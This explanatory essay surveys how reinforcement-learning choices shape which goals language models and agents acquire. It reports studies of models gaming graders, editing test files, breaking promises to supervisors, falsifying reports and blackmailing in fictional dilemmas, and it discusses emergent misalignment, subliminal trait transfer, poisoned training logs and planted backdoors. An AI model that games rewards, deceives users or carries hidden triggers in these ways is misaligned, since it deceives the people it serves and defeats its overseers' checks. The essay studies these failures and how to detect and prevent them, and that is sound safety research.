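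The amount of training also affects which goal a model pursues. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The mouse first moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and only later went straight to the cheese. A developer who stopped training before this last stage would have had an agent that pursued the cheese's most common location.

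#### Actor and critic learned different goals

The CoinRun agents used PPO, so they had a critic as well as an actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic, like the actor, had not learned the right goal. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

The critic's goal also differed from the actor's. In training, the level ended at a solid wall, so the goals of moving right and reaching the wall led to the same behavior. The researchers then made the wall passable. The critic gave its highest value estimates just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

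This is a rare case where a single training run shows what two kinds of learning took from the same experience. If the critic had chosen the moves, the agent would presumably have stopped at the wall. Giving learned values control over behaviour could therefore change which wrong goal a system pursues. It would not have fixed the problem here, since neither the actor nor the critic valued the coin. The critic had learned only from situations that the actor visited, so the result doesn't show what Q-learning on a broader dataset would have learned.

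### Planning without a built-in planner

One argument in the debate over Turner's post was that systems like AlphaZero are worrying because they explicitly search for high-value actions. But a network can learn to plan even without a built-in search procedure.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The agent is *model-free*, meaning that it has no separate model of the game for simulating moves. The researchers searched its internal activity for concepts useful for planning and saw plans form there. Altering these plans changed the agent's behaviour accordingly, so the plans helped control its moves. The planning emerged together with an ability to play better when given extra computation. It resembled a search that works from both ends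 of the problem and follows several routes in parallel.

A model-free agent can also plan in less artificial environments. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to find food and survive in a simulated world. The agents learned to explore systematically, remember several food patches and plan future visits. The researchers could detect these abilities only with analysis methods from neuroscience, so a developer who looked only at the agents' scores would have missed them.

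These results weaken the claim that off-policy methods would introduce planning into systems that would otherwise lack it. Neither study compares learning rules, though, so value learning might still produce planning sooner or more often. Even then, an agent can plan well towards a goal its developers intended.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Large language models can represent the fact that a grader scores them, so researchers can test directly whether they pursue its approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition excludes models that only have habits that happen to score well.

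They measured it by changing those beliefs. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents explained that OpenAI's grader prefers Python code written with list comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies could not simply imitate what they had read.

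Both copies then wrote code. If R₁ is the share of programs with comprehensions from the first copy and R₂ the share from the second, the measure is

log [R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log [R₂/(1 − R₂)]

A positive number means the model followed the grader's preference. The opposing preference is necessary because, in earlier trials, models that learned what one party wanted often assumed that others wanted the same. Without it, a model that switched to comprehensions might have been trying to please users.

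The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

#### Results from o3

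They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the results changed much less during training.

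Code style is harmless, so another experiment made honesty conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
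| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only in that condition could have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

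Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that an outside group had trained on coding tasks where editing the test files earned reward. On one measure of coding style, the trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

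The o3 results compare more training with less in a single run, and the tests of reward-hacking models compare them with models that lacked that training, so neither shows what a different learning rule would do. The tasks were also mostly short, and the result may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents or the training on them needed more work. Olmo may also have learned to pursue something else.

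#### Why a critic might make a difference

Value learning could plausibly increase reward-seeking, though this is an inference that these experiments don't test. A critic is trained to predict the score, and anything in the transcript that reveals how the grader works, such as a test script or a rubric, improves its predictions. Training therefore encourages the critic to represent the grader. If the system then chooses the command with the highest predicted score, its behaviour depends on that representation, and it fits the definition of reward-seeking. GRPO, by contrast, strengthens a model's reasoning about the grader only when that reasoning appears in attempts that score well.

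The argument is much weaker if every task has the same kind of grader. A critic could then predict scores from whether the tests pass, without representing the grader. Its goal would be a correlate of reward, as in CoinRun.

### How varied training could favour reward-seeking

Variety in training might therefore help or hurt alignment. Randomizing the coin's position taught the CoinRun agent to pursue the intended goal, but a language model trained on many tasks may learn to pursue the grader's approval if that is the only strategy that works on all of them.

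Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. The measurements are meant to help researchers compare and test arguments about training pressures, which are now mostly qualitative. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the same question using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population.

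A simple version of the equation shows the idea. Suppose that each update multiplies an attempt's probability by exp(ηA), where A is its advantage and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities. Let s be 1 for attempts that have the trait and 0 for the others. For small steps,

change in the trait's frequency ≈ η · Cov(s, A)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly the trait and the advantage go together. If 10% of a repair agent's attempts mention the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. With η = 1, mentions of the grader rise from 10% of attempts to about 11.8%.

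Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the trait did not cause the model's success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* trained a small artificial policy with GRPO, giving each action a quality that determined its reward and a trait that was only correlated with that quality. Traits became more common if they went with high reward and rarer if they went with low reward. A rise in how often a model mentions graders is therefore weak evidence that it seeks reward, unless changing its beliefs about the grader also changes what it does.

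*Physics of RL* uses a separate toy model to predict when training will favour reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about reward, over behaviours that score well without that reasoning. In this model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and greater diversity can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. On a log-log plot of diversity against the initial frequency of reward-seeking, the boundary between the two outcomes is almost a straight line.

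A made-up example shows why. Suppose 1,000 updates are divided equally among ten tasks, and each update makes a successful strategy 1% more likely relative to the alternatives. A trick that works on one task gets 100 updates and becomes 2.7 times as likely. A strategy that works on all ten gets 1,000 updates and becomes about 21,000 times as likely. The general strategy could start thousands of times rarer than the trick and still overtake it. With a single task, both would get 1,000 updates and the general strategy would have no advantage. The example ignores that a very rare strategy would seldom appear in an attempt, so its probability would grow more slowly at first.

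Seeking reward is only one of the strategies that work across many tasks. Reading error messages carefully is another, and training on varied tasks should favour both. The troubling case is when graders have flaws and anticipating those flaws earns more reward than doing the work.

#### Does a replay buffer count as variety?

A replay buffer filled from many tasks probably counts as varied training, but this is an inference from the toy models, where the important factor is the number of different tasks on which a strategy succeeds. On-policy training can also draw on many tasks, so a buffer adds variety only if it includes tasks the model would not otherwise get, such as ones too slow or expensive to attempt again. Training on the same session four times adds updates without adding tasks.

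A method that reinforces recorded text can't reinforce reasoning about a grader if no session in the buffer contains any. But a critic could still learn from the rewards which signs of a grader predict a high score. So even with identical data, variety may encourage reward-seeking more under value learning than under imitation of successful sessions.

### A learned critic for a language-model agent

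*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) is the nearest direct test of adding learned values to a language model. It presents a method meant to improve how GPT-4 handles long interactions, including negotiation and persuasion, without training GPT-4 itself. The paper tests the method on persuasion, online shopping and Avalon, a game in which players hide their roles.

For persuasion, they first collected 2,500 conversations in which GPT-3.5 asked a simulated donor to give to the charity Save the Children. A language model summarized each conversation up to a given point, and GPT-3 turned the summary into a list of numbers. A small network then learned Q(s, a, g), where s is the conversation so far, a is the agent's next strategy and g is a possible later state of the conversation. The reward is 1 on reaching g and 0 otherwise, and the target for Q is

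r(s, g) + γ V(s', g)

so the critic bootstraps from old data. Its output is meant to be the probability of reaching g. The training method is IQL, which failed on the longest robot tasks, but these conversations had at most ten turns.

Before the agent acts, a language model proposes four possible outcomes, two good and two bad, and the critic estimates how likely each one is. GPT-4 reads the estimates and may revise its strategy. In one conversation, the donor called donations a waste of money, and GPT-4 planned to describe the charity's achievements. The critic gave the donor an 11% chance of becoming interested and a 58% chance of remaining unconvinced. GPT-4 then switched to offering financial reports and outside endorsements.

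IQL may also overestimate the risk of bad outcomes, because it has a setting that makes V give more weight to the recorded actions that were best at reaching g. If g is a refusal to donate, those actions are the strategies most likely to cause a refusal.

| Method | Shopping success | Avalon wins | Average donation (maximum $2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with a prompt to reason | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
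| Best result from methods that simulate 30 possible futures | 48% | 42% | $0.78 |
| Critic gives only the chance of success | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| GPT-4 picks from five strategies instead of revising one | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |
| Full method | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

The full method clearly improved on GPT-4 alone. In Avalon, it took about a tenth as long per decision as the best search method, but its lead in performance could be chance because each figure comes from only 100 runs. Two versions of a method that trained GPT-2 directly on the tasks did worse than the full method, but GPT-2 is much weaker than GPT-4, so this is weak evidence about which kind of training is better. Agent Q, which trained a stronger model than GPT-2, Mixtral-7B, on recorded shopping sessions and then searched through 30 simulated futures, matched the full method's 48% success rate in shopping. GPT-3.5 simulated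 the donors, and real people might respond differently.

The critic probably made the agent more goal-directed, as defined at the start, because it helped the agent change its approach when the donor was sceptical. But the goal came from the prompt. The critic learned which outcomes tend to follow which strategies (an "is", in Byrnes's terms), and GPT-4 determined which outcomes were desirable (an "ought"). The same critic could help an agent avoid pressuring a donor if that goal were in the prompt. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method includes no protection against harmful persuasion.

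A critic that predicts only success has a goal built into it, but it added almost nothing here. This is weak evidence that such critics are harmless, because GPT-4 could ignore the critic's predictions. Hong and colleagues did not test a system that always takes the action with the highest predicted value and so cannot ignore the critic.

### Separating the learning rule from the amount of training

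The conflict between actor and critic in CoinRun and the gains in *Planning without Search* are evidence about learned values, although neither compares two ways of training the same model. The o3 results and the stages of the cheese-seeking mouse are evidence about the amount of training, and the results with randomly placed coins are evidence about its variety.

A direct experiment would train three copies of one language model on the same repair tasks, with the same grader and the same number of sessions. The first would train on fresh sessions with a policy gradient. The second would learn values by bootstrapping from a replay buffer and use them to choose its commands. The third would train on the same buffer with a method such as OAPL, which doesn't bootstrap between steps, so that researchers could separate the effect of learning values from the effect of training on old data.

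The researchers would then move the tests, include a faulty one, and change each copy's beliefs about the grader. They would need to compare versions with similar scores, because a more capable agent adapts better whatever its goal, and with similar numbers of updates, because a buffer allows many more updates from the same sessions. If the value-trained copy still responded more strongly to beliefs about the grader, the learning rule would be the likely cause.

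A separate critic would also have to learn from the invented documents. If only the actor learned from them, the critic would still choose commands based on what it had previously learned about the grader, and the test would miss the reward-seeking. Researchers could start with a CoinRun experiment, which needs fewer resources, by training several PPO agents and several Q-learning agents on the same levels and then testing them with the coin moved.

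## Training on old data and on other agents' data

What a model learns also depends on whose behaviour is in the training data. Cohen and colleagues argue that using other agents' records would avoid a lot of repeated work. A model may need thousands of attempts to find one correct solution to a hard programming problem, and with on-policy training the next run has to find it again. Training on other agents' successes also depends less on what the model chooses to try.

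The same records can contain behaviour that developers don't want, and imitation and value learning take different things from it.

### A lie in a sales log

Suppose a software company trains a sales agent on a log of 1,000 conversations between its staff and its customers. In each one, the customer asks whether the software works offline, which it doesn't. The staff admitted this in 950 conversations and made 285 sales. In the other 50, they said it worked offline and made 40 sales. A sale earns a reward of 1. The agent starts as a language model that would tell this lie in one conversation in 10,000.

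An agent trained to imitate the recorded conversations tells the lie as often as it appears in them, which is 5% of the time. As Cheng and colleagues point out, the usual imitation loss makes every recorded answer more likely whatever its reward, so developers normally remove the low-scoring answers first. If the company keeps only the 325 conversations that ended in a sale, the agent's rate of lying rises to 12%, because 40 of those conversations contain the lie.

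Using a policy gradient on fresh samples instead of the log delays the lying but doesn't prevent it. If the agent practises on similar customers in batches of 1,000 conversations, about 90% of the early batches contain no lie, so they can't reinforce lying. But lying closes 80% of deals and honesty closes 30%, so once a batch includes a lie, training makes lying more common. With the simplified update from the previous section and a step size of 1, the odds of lying would grow by an average factor of 1.65 per update, and the agent would lie in most conversations after 19 updates.

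Q-learning on the log assigns a value of 0.8 to the lie and 0.3 to the honest answer. A policy that takes the highest-value action therefore lies every time, even though the lie was rare, someone else told it, and the model itself would hardly ever have tried it. A KL penalty makes lying rare only if it is strong enough. The optimal policy lies 69% of the time when the penalty coefficient β is 0.05 and 1.5% of the time when β is 0.1.

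| Training method | How often the agent lies |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of the whole log | 5% |
| Imitation of the conversations that ended in a sale | 12% |
| Policy gradient on fresh samples | 0.01% at first, rising once the lie turns up |
| Q-learning on the log, no penalty | 100% |
| Q-learning on the log, KL penalty with β = 0.05 | 69% at the optimum |

Averaging the recorded outcomes gives the same two values, so bootstrapping does not cause this. Bootstrapping could even help. Suppose 70% of the deceived buyers later get a refund, which cancels the reward, but the refunds appear only in separate support records. A critic that connected the two kinds of record would value the lie at 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, less than the honest answer, though it would still favour lies that customers never discover.

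Imitation and value learning also differ in what they learn about the speaker. If one employee told all 50 lies, a model that imitates the log can learn to associate lying with that employee's style and stay honest when it writes like the others. A critic predicts whether the customer will buy, so the employee's identity is relevant only if it affects sales.

### Narrow training data and broad misbehaviour

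Imitating bad behaviour in one setting can make a model behave badly in others, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts the first demonstration, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in situations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did neither, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching.

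Taylor and colleagues produced the same effect with School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit flaws in the grading method. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced both results and also found broad misalignment after training on a much more innocent dataset of unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associates the odd answers with some ill intent and shifts away from its usual helpful character.

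That explanation is one of several, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the question open because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different data and models. The effect also varies. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment after OpenAI researchers fine-tuned it on records of reward hacking. However, an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active, which they suggest could serve as an early warning.

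In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied where the misbehaviour spreads, using 12 datasets that combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). A model trained on bad answers from one dataset misbehaved most on prompts with the same task, and the topic mattered less. By analogy, a sales agent that learned to deceive buyers might be more likely to deceive people who want medical advice than to write a dishonest summary of a sales report. Training on good answers from almost any of the datasets removed most of the misalignment, whichever dataset had caused it.

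All these experiments used supervised training, which makes the recorded text more likely, so their results may not carry over directly to value learning. The teaching example suggests that much depends on what the text implies about its writer, but a separate critic never learns to write the text. It learns that lying is rewarded. If that lesson generalizes, the critic may also give a high value to telling a user that failing tests have passed, without any change in the model's character. In a method like ReVal, which uses the model's own logits as values, the model's character and its values could change together, because raising the value of a lie also makes the model more likely to write one. Unlike plain imitation, value learning lowers the probability of lies that failed, but most of the lies in the sales log succeeded.

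### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and named it *subliminal learning*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, have it continue sequences of numbers, and remove any answer that refers to the trait. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same starting model, on the remaining answers, and the student comes to prefer owls too.

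Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student shared a starting model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling the teacher to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its internal activations. That vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. The easiest way for an identical model to match those numbers is to learn a similar vector, and with it the preference for owls. A different model represents owls differently. Blank and colleagues found that adding a vector from the model OLMo to OLMo's own activations made it worse at predicting numbers generated by Qwen.

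Preferences can pass through numbers even between unrelated models, though usually very weakly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students, most with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's preferred animal than any student in the control group, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control student, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

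A replay buffer meets the shared-model condition almost perfectly, because earlier versions of the same model wrote its contents. If developers trained a bad habit out of a model, old answers in the buffer could in principle bring some of it back, even if none of them showed the habit. The limits on how stale the data can be, which keep training stable, would also limit this effect. Logs written by people don't carry this risk, although people's bad habits are often visible in what they write.

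#### Whether value learning would pass on a hidden trait

These experiments also used supervised training, and the loss that Cheng and colleagues use for old data should behave differently. Like OAPL's loss, it raises or lowers an answer's probability depending on whether the reward is above or below the prompt's value, V\*. If every number sequence earns the same reward, V\* equals that reward, so training should not change the model, even if a teacher model that favors owls generated the whole dataset. Repeating the owl experiment with this loss would test the prediction.

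In practice, however, developers borrow answers from a stronger teacher model when those answers score higher. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the original model is right half the time, and β is 1. Each correct answer from the teacher, including any traces of the teacher it contains, should then become 1.46 times as likely as it was under the original model. Correct answers without those traces have the same target increase, but training raises the probability only of answers in the data.

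Fresh data doesn't remove the risk either. Askin and colleagues tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes every answer and a misaligned teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each token. The student still became misaligned, and more so than when it imitated the teacher's answers. In actor–critic training, the critic also scores what the actor writes, though the comparison is loose because a critic predicts reward instead of expressing its own preferences. Still, the comparison suggests that developers should worry about who trained the scorer as well as who wrote the data.

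### Other data that makes a model behave better

Developers also use off-policy data to improve alignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. The researchers had a model respond to thousands of similar dilemmas and kept only the responses that avoided the harmful action. Training on these responses lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They then generated the responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about ethics and defer to people, and removed the instructions before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%.

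Their best dataset was even further from the test, and consisted of conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the dilemmas as training on 85 million tokens of the more similar data, and gave better results on a broader assessment. The responses mattered a great deal, since skipping the step in which Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution left the misbehaviour rate at 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that it would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage hacking.

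The drop from 15% to 3% would be hard to reproduce with value learning. The model avoided the harmful action in both datasets, which differed mainly in the reasoning it gave. A critic trained on whether the model took the harmful action would assign both kinds of response the same value. To get the same benefit from value learning, developers would need a reward that also scored the reasoning, and a grader able to judge it.

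#### Generating under one prompt and training under another

Removing the extra instructions before training is one example of *recontextualization*, which means generating an answer under one prompt and training on it under another. This makes the data off-policy even if the model has just written it. Suppose a model answers honestly 90% of the time with an instruction to be honest and 30% of the time without it. The importance weight for an honest answer is then 0.3/0.9, or a third. The method works because developers don't apply these weights, which would give the same average update as sampling without the instruction and so cancel the benefit.

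In *inoculation prompting*, the developer keeps the bad answers in the training data and adds an instruction to the prompt that asks for them. In a simple test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalized Spanish, each with an instruction to speak Spanish. When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code, reward-hacking and odd-tastes datasets greatly reduced emergent misalignment from all three. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

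This can also work during reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt when the prompt pointed to it, and almost never after researchers removed that line. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites evidence that inoculation protects only partially against reward hacking, and that a later prompt worded like the inoculation can trigger misalignment even if the later prompt means the opposite.

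Inoculation may not work on a critic. If the company adds "say whatever closes the sale" to the 50 dishonest conversations, a model that imitates them can learn to lie only when that line is present. But customers never see the line, so it doesn't affect whether they buy, and training a critic to predict sales would do little to make its estimates depend on it. The critic would probably value the lie at about 0.8 with or without the instruction. Strong pessimism might help, because the log would no longer contain any lies told without the instruction. This is a guess about how critics generalize, but testing it on a small model would take little compute.

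### Does on-policy training disturb a model less?

Training on other agents' data might also damage what a model has already learned. The earlier finding that training on a model's own samples keeps it near its starting point comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task. When both methods scored similarly on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

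To find the cause, the researchers compared four methods on the science questions. Two were on-policy, meaning they trained on fresh samples from the model, and two trained on fixed data. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods changed the model less and caused less forgetting, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task alone, predicted most of the forgetting.

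A small example shows why fresh samples keep a model close to where it started. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If it samples answers and reinforces the correct ones, it can reach a perfect score by giving A 75% of the time and B 25%, the same 3:1 ratio as before. The KL divergence from the original model is then 0.92. If an outside dataset contains only B, a model trained to imitate it also reaches a perfect score, but its divergence is 2.3.

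However, outside data doesn't have to be this disruptive. For a toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues built a supervised dataset that kept the model as close as possible to its starting point, and training on it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They didn't study methods that use a replay buffer, but their account suggests that a buffer of the model's own recent answers would be fairly safe and a log of human sales calls less so.

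Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, doubt that the source of the data matters much. They trained small student models to match larger teacher models, varying one factor at a time. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, scores on unrelated tests moved by at most 1.3 points at a low learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times as high. Fresh samples helped students with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, and in some settings made them copy less of the teacher's style. The students learned from a teacher's probabilities rather than from rewards, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Still, it weakens the claim that switching to off-policy data necessarily removes a restraint, since a lower learning rate might restore it.

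Results from robots are also mixed. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks through reinforcement learning, and far more when they learned through supervised fine-tuning instead. But *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier case in which reinforcement learning without a KL penalty made progress and then collapsed, apparently because the model had forgotten what it knew.

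None of these studies measured alignment itself. A model that stays close to the original on average could still behave differently on the few prompts that matter for alignment.

### Robots that learn from three sources

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence announced π\*0.6, a model trained at scale on human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections in which a person took over partway through an attempt. A value function estimates how close the robot is to finishing. The training software uses these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected, and the policy learns to imitate every action, given its label. In use, the policy receives the "better" label, so it produces actions like those that had that label in training. This method more than doubled successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso.

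π\*0.6 is an example of large-scale learning from mixed data more than of Q-learning, because its value function learns from complete recorded outcomes, without bootstrapping. It also resembles the prompt-swapping methods, because it trains on good and bad behaviour together and uses a label to distinguish them.

The same recipe would favor the lie if applied to the sales log. The chance of a sale is 0.325 before the agent answers, 0.8 after the lie and 0.3 after the honest answer, so the recipe would label the lie "better" and the honest answer "worse". Human corrections could help, because Physical Intelligence labels every correction as good, whatever happens next. If a supervisor interrupted a lie and told the customer the truth, that answer would count as good even if the customer then left. But the recorded lies would still be labeled "better", so the company would need many such corrections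 or would have to relabel the lies.

### Inspecting a log before training on it

An advantage of stored data is that people can check it before training on it. Someone who knew the company's software could find the 50 lies in the log. If the model is trained by imitation, deleting the lies is enough. If the training uses a critic, it is safer to keep the lies and change their rewards to 0, so that the critic learns that lying earns no reward. Without those examples, the critic would have to estimate the value of lying from similar conversations, and its estimate might be too high.

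Inspection works less well when no single record shows the problem. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete things unnecessarily. They then had it do safe tasks, such as reading files and listing directories, and threw out every session that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean". Students trained on the remaining sessions chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model, although separate training runs ranged from 9% to 60%. When the agents could act over several turns, 33.9% of the students' sessions ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

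A language model that checked the records one by one did not stop the transfer. Dang and colleagues suggest this is because a filter can itself leave a pattern across the whole dataset that no single record shows. In one run, their filter removed 336 of 400 sessions. Askin and colleagues cite a similar finding from production training, where removing the episodes of reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed. Checking records one by one also misses any plan that a critic assembles from several of them.

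Attackers can also tamper with stored data, and a critic can be more vulnerable to this than an imitator. Suppose an attacker adds ten invented conversations to the sales log, in which the agent sends the customer to an outside payment page and makes a sale every time. An agent that imitates the log would do this about 1% of the time. A critic would give this action a value of 1, higher than anything else in the log, because there are no real examples to contradict the invented ones. Pessimism may not prevent this. If the penalty is 1/√n for an action with n examples, the invented action still has a value of 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the lie and 0.27 for honesty.

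One defence is to recompute the rewards instead of trusting the recorded ones. Cheng and colleagues rescore every borrowed solution with their own checker before training, so a false score in the data would have no effect. This works for mathematics, but a sale can't be rerun to check its reward. MCVL's filter, which rejects experiences that would lead the agent away from its current values, might catch the payment page if the critic had first been trained on clean data.

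Attackers can also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 secure programs and 6,000 insecure ones, with a secret marker in the prompts for the insecure programs. The model became misaligned only when a prompt contained the marker. They largely prevented this by adding an instruction to all the training data that described an assistant who turns evil at "an unusual token". A defender would need to suspect a backdoor to do this, but wouldn't need to know the trigger or which records were bad. The defence relies on the model connecting the instruction with the behaviour, so it has the same weakness as other inoculation prompts when training uses a critic.

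On-policy agents are also exposed to poisoned data, since an agent that browses the web during training can load pages an attacker wrote. But its developers can block those pages, and later updates won't include them, whereas a poisoned record in a replay buffer keeps contributing to updates until it leaves the buffer or someone finds and removes it.

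## What can be read from a value function

Checking a log record by record doesn't show which plans a critic has assembled from it, but the critic's value estimates might. Suppose an overseer plots the estimate at each step of a repair session. It stays near 0.30 while the agent reads files and tries two fixes, then rises to 0.72 when the agent edits a test file. No reward arrived at that step, so with γ = 1 the temporal-difference error is 0.42. The overseer knows to inspect that edit because the critic's predicted score rose sharply there.

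The critic's estimate may have risen because the test was wrong and correcting it was part of a proper repair, or because the edit disabled a test that the program was failing. The overseer can learn more by adding a line to the transcript stating that a separate set of correct tests will decide the reward, then running the critic again. If the estimate drops back to 0.30, the higher prediction depended on the edited file. If it stays near 0.72, the critic probably rates the program itself as repaired.

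How much an overseer learns this way depends on the accuracy of the estimates and on the form they take.

| Form of the estimate | What an overseer can read | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single number from a separate critic | How promising each step looks | Gives no reasons and is often inaccurate |
| Token probabilities compared with the original model's | Which actions training has favoured | Misses changes caused by tool output |
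| Written reasoning followed by a score | A number and an argument for it | The argument may not be what produced the number |
| A critique in prose | A predicted outcome and suggested changes | Details can get lost, and the actor may not need the critique |

### Numbers and token probabilities

Ordinary critics can estimate the chance of success poorly even on mathematics problems. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) froze an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its chance of success from partial solutions. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and the error varied sharply between random seeds. In another test, the critic picked the continuation with the best chance of success 60% of the time from two candidates and 20% of the time from eight, compared with 50% and 12.5% for random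 guessing.

The researchers' theoretical reason is that a critic that outputs a number in one pass through the network can do only a fixed number of sequential computations, and adding parameters without adding layers doesn't change that. Computing a value exactly can require many steps that each depend on earlier ones. Writing out intermediate reasoning allows more steps. The argument concerns worst cases and assumes that the reasoning can get longer as the problem gets larger.

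An overseer could instead compare the model's token probabilities with those of the original model. If training with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, the log of the ratio for an action equals the action's value minus the state's value, divided by the penalty coefficient β. With β at 0.05, an action worth 0.42 more than its state would be e⁸·⁴, or about 4,400, times as likely as before training.

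Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) tested this in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, and it worked badly. For each paragraph of a mathematics solution, they generated four candidates and kept the one with the highest score. Scoring with these log-ratios gave an average accuracy of 63.5% across three models, below the 66.1% from choosing at random. The formula holds only for the optimal policy, so incomplete training may explain the failure.

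### A critic that reasons before scoring

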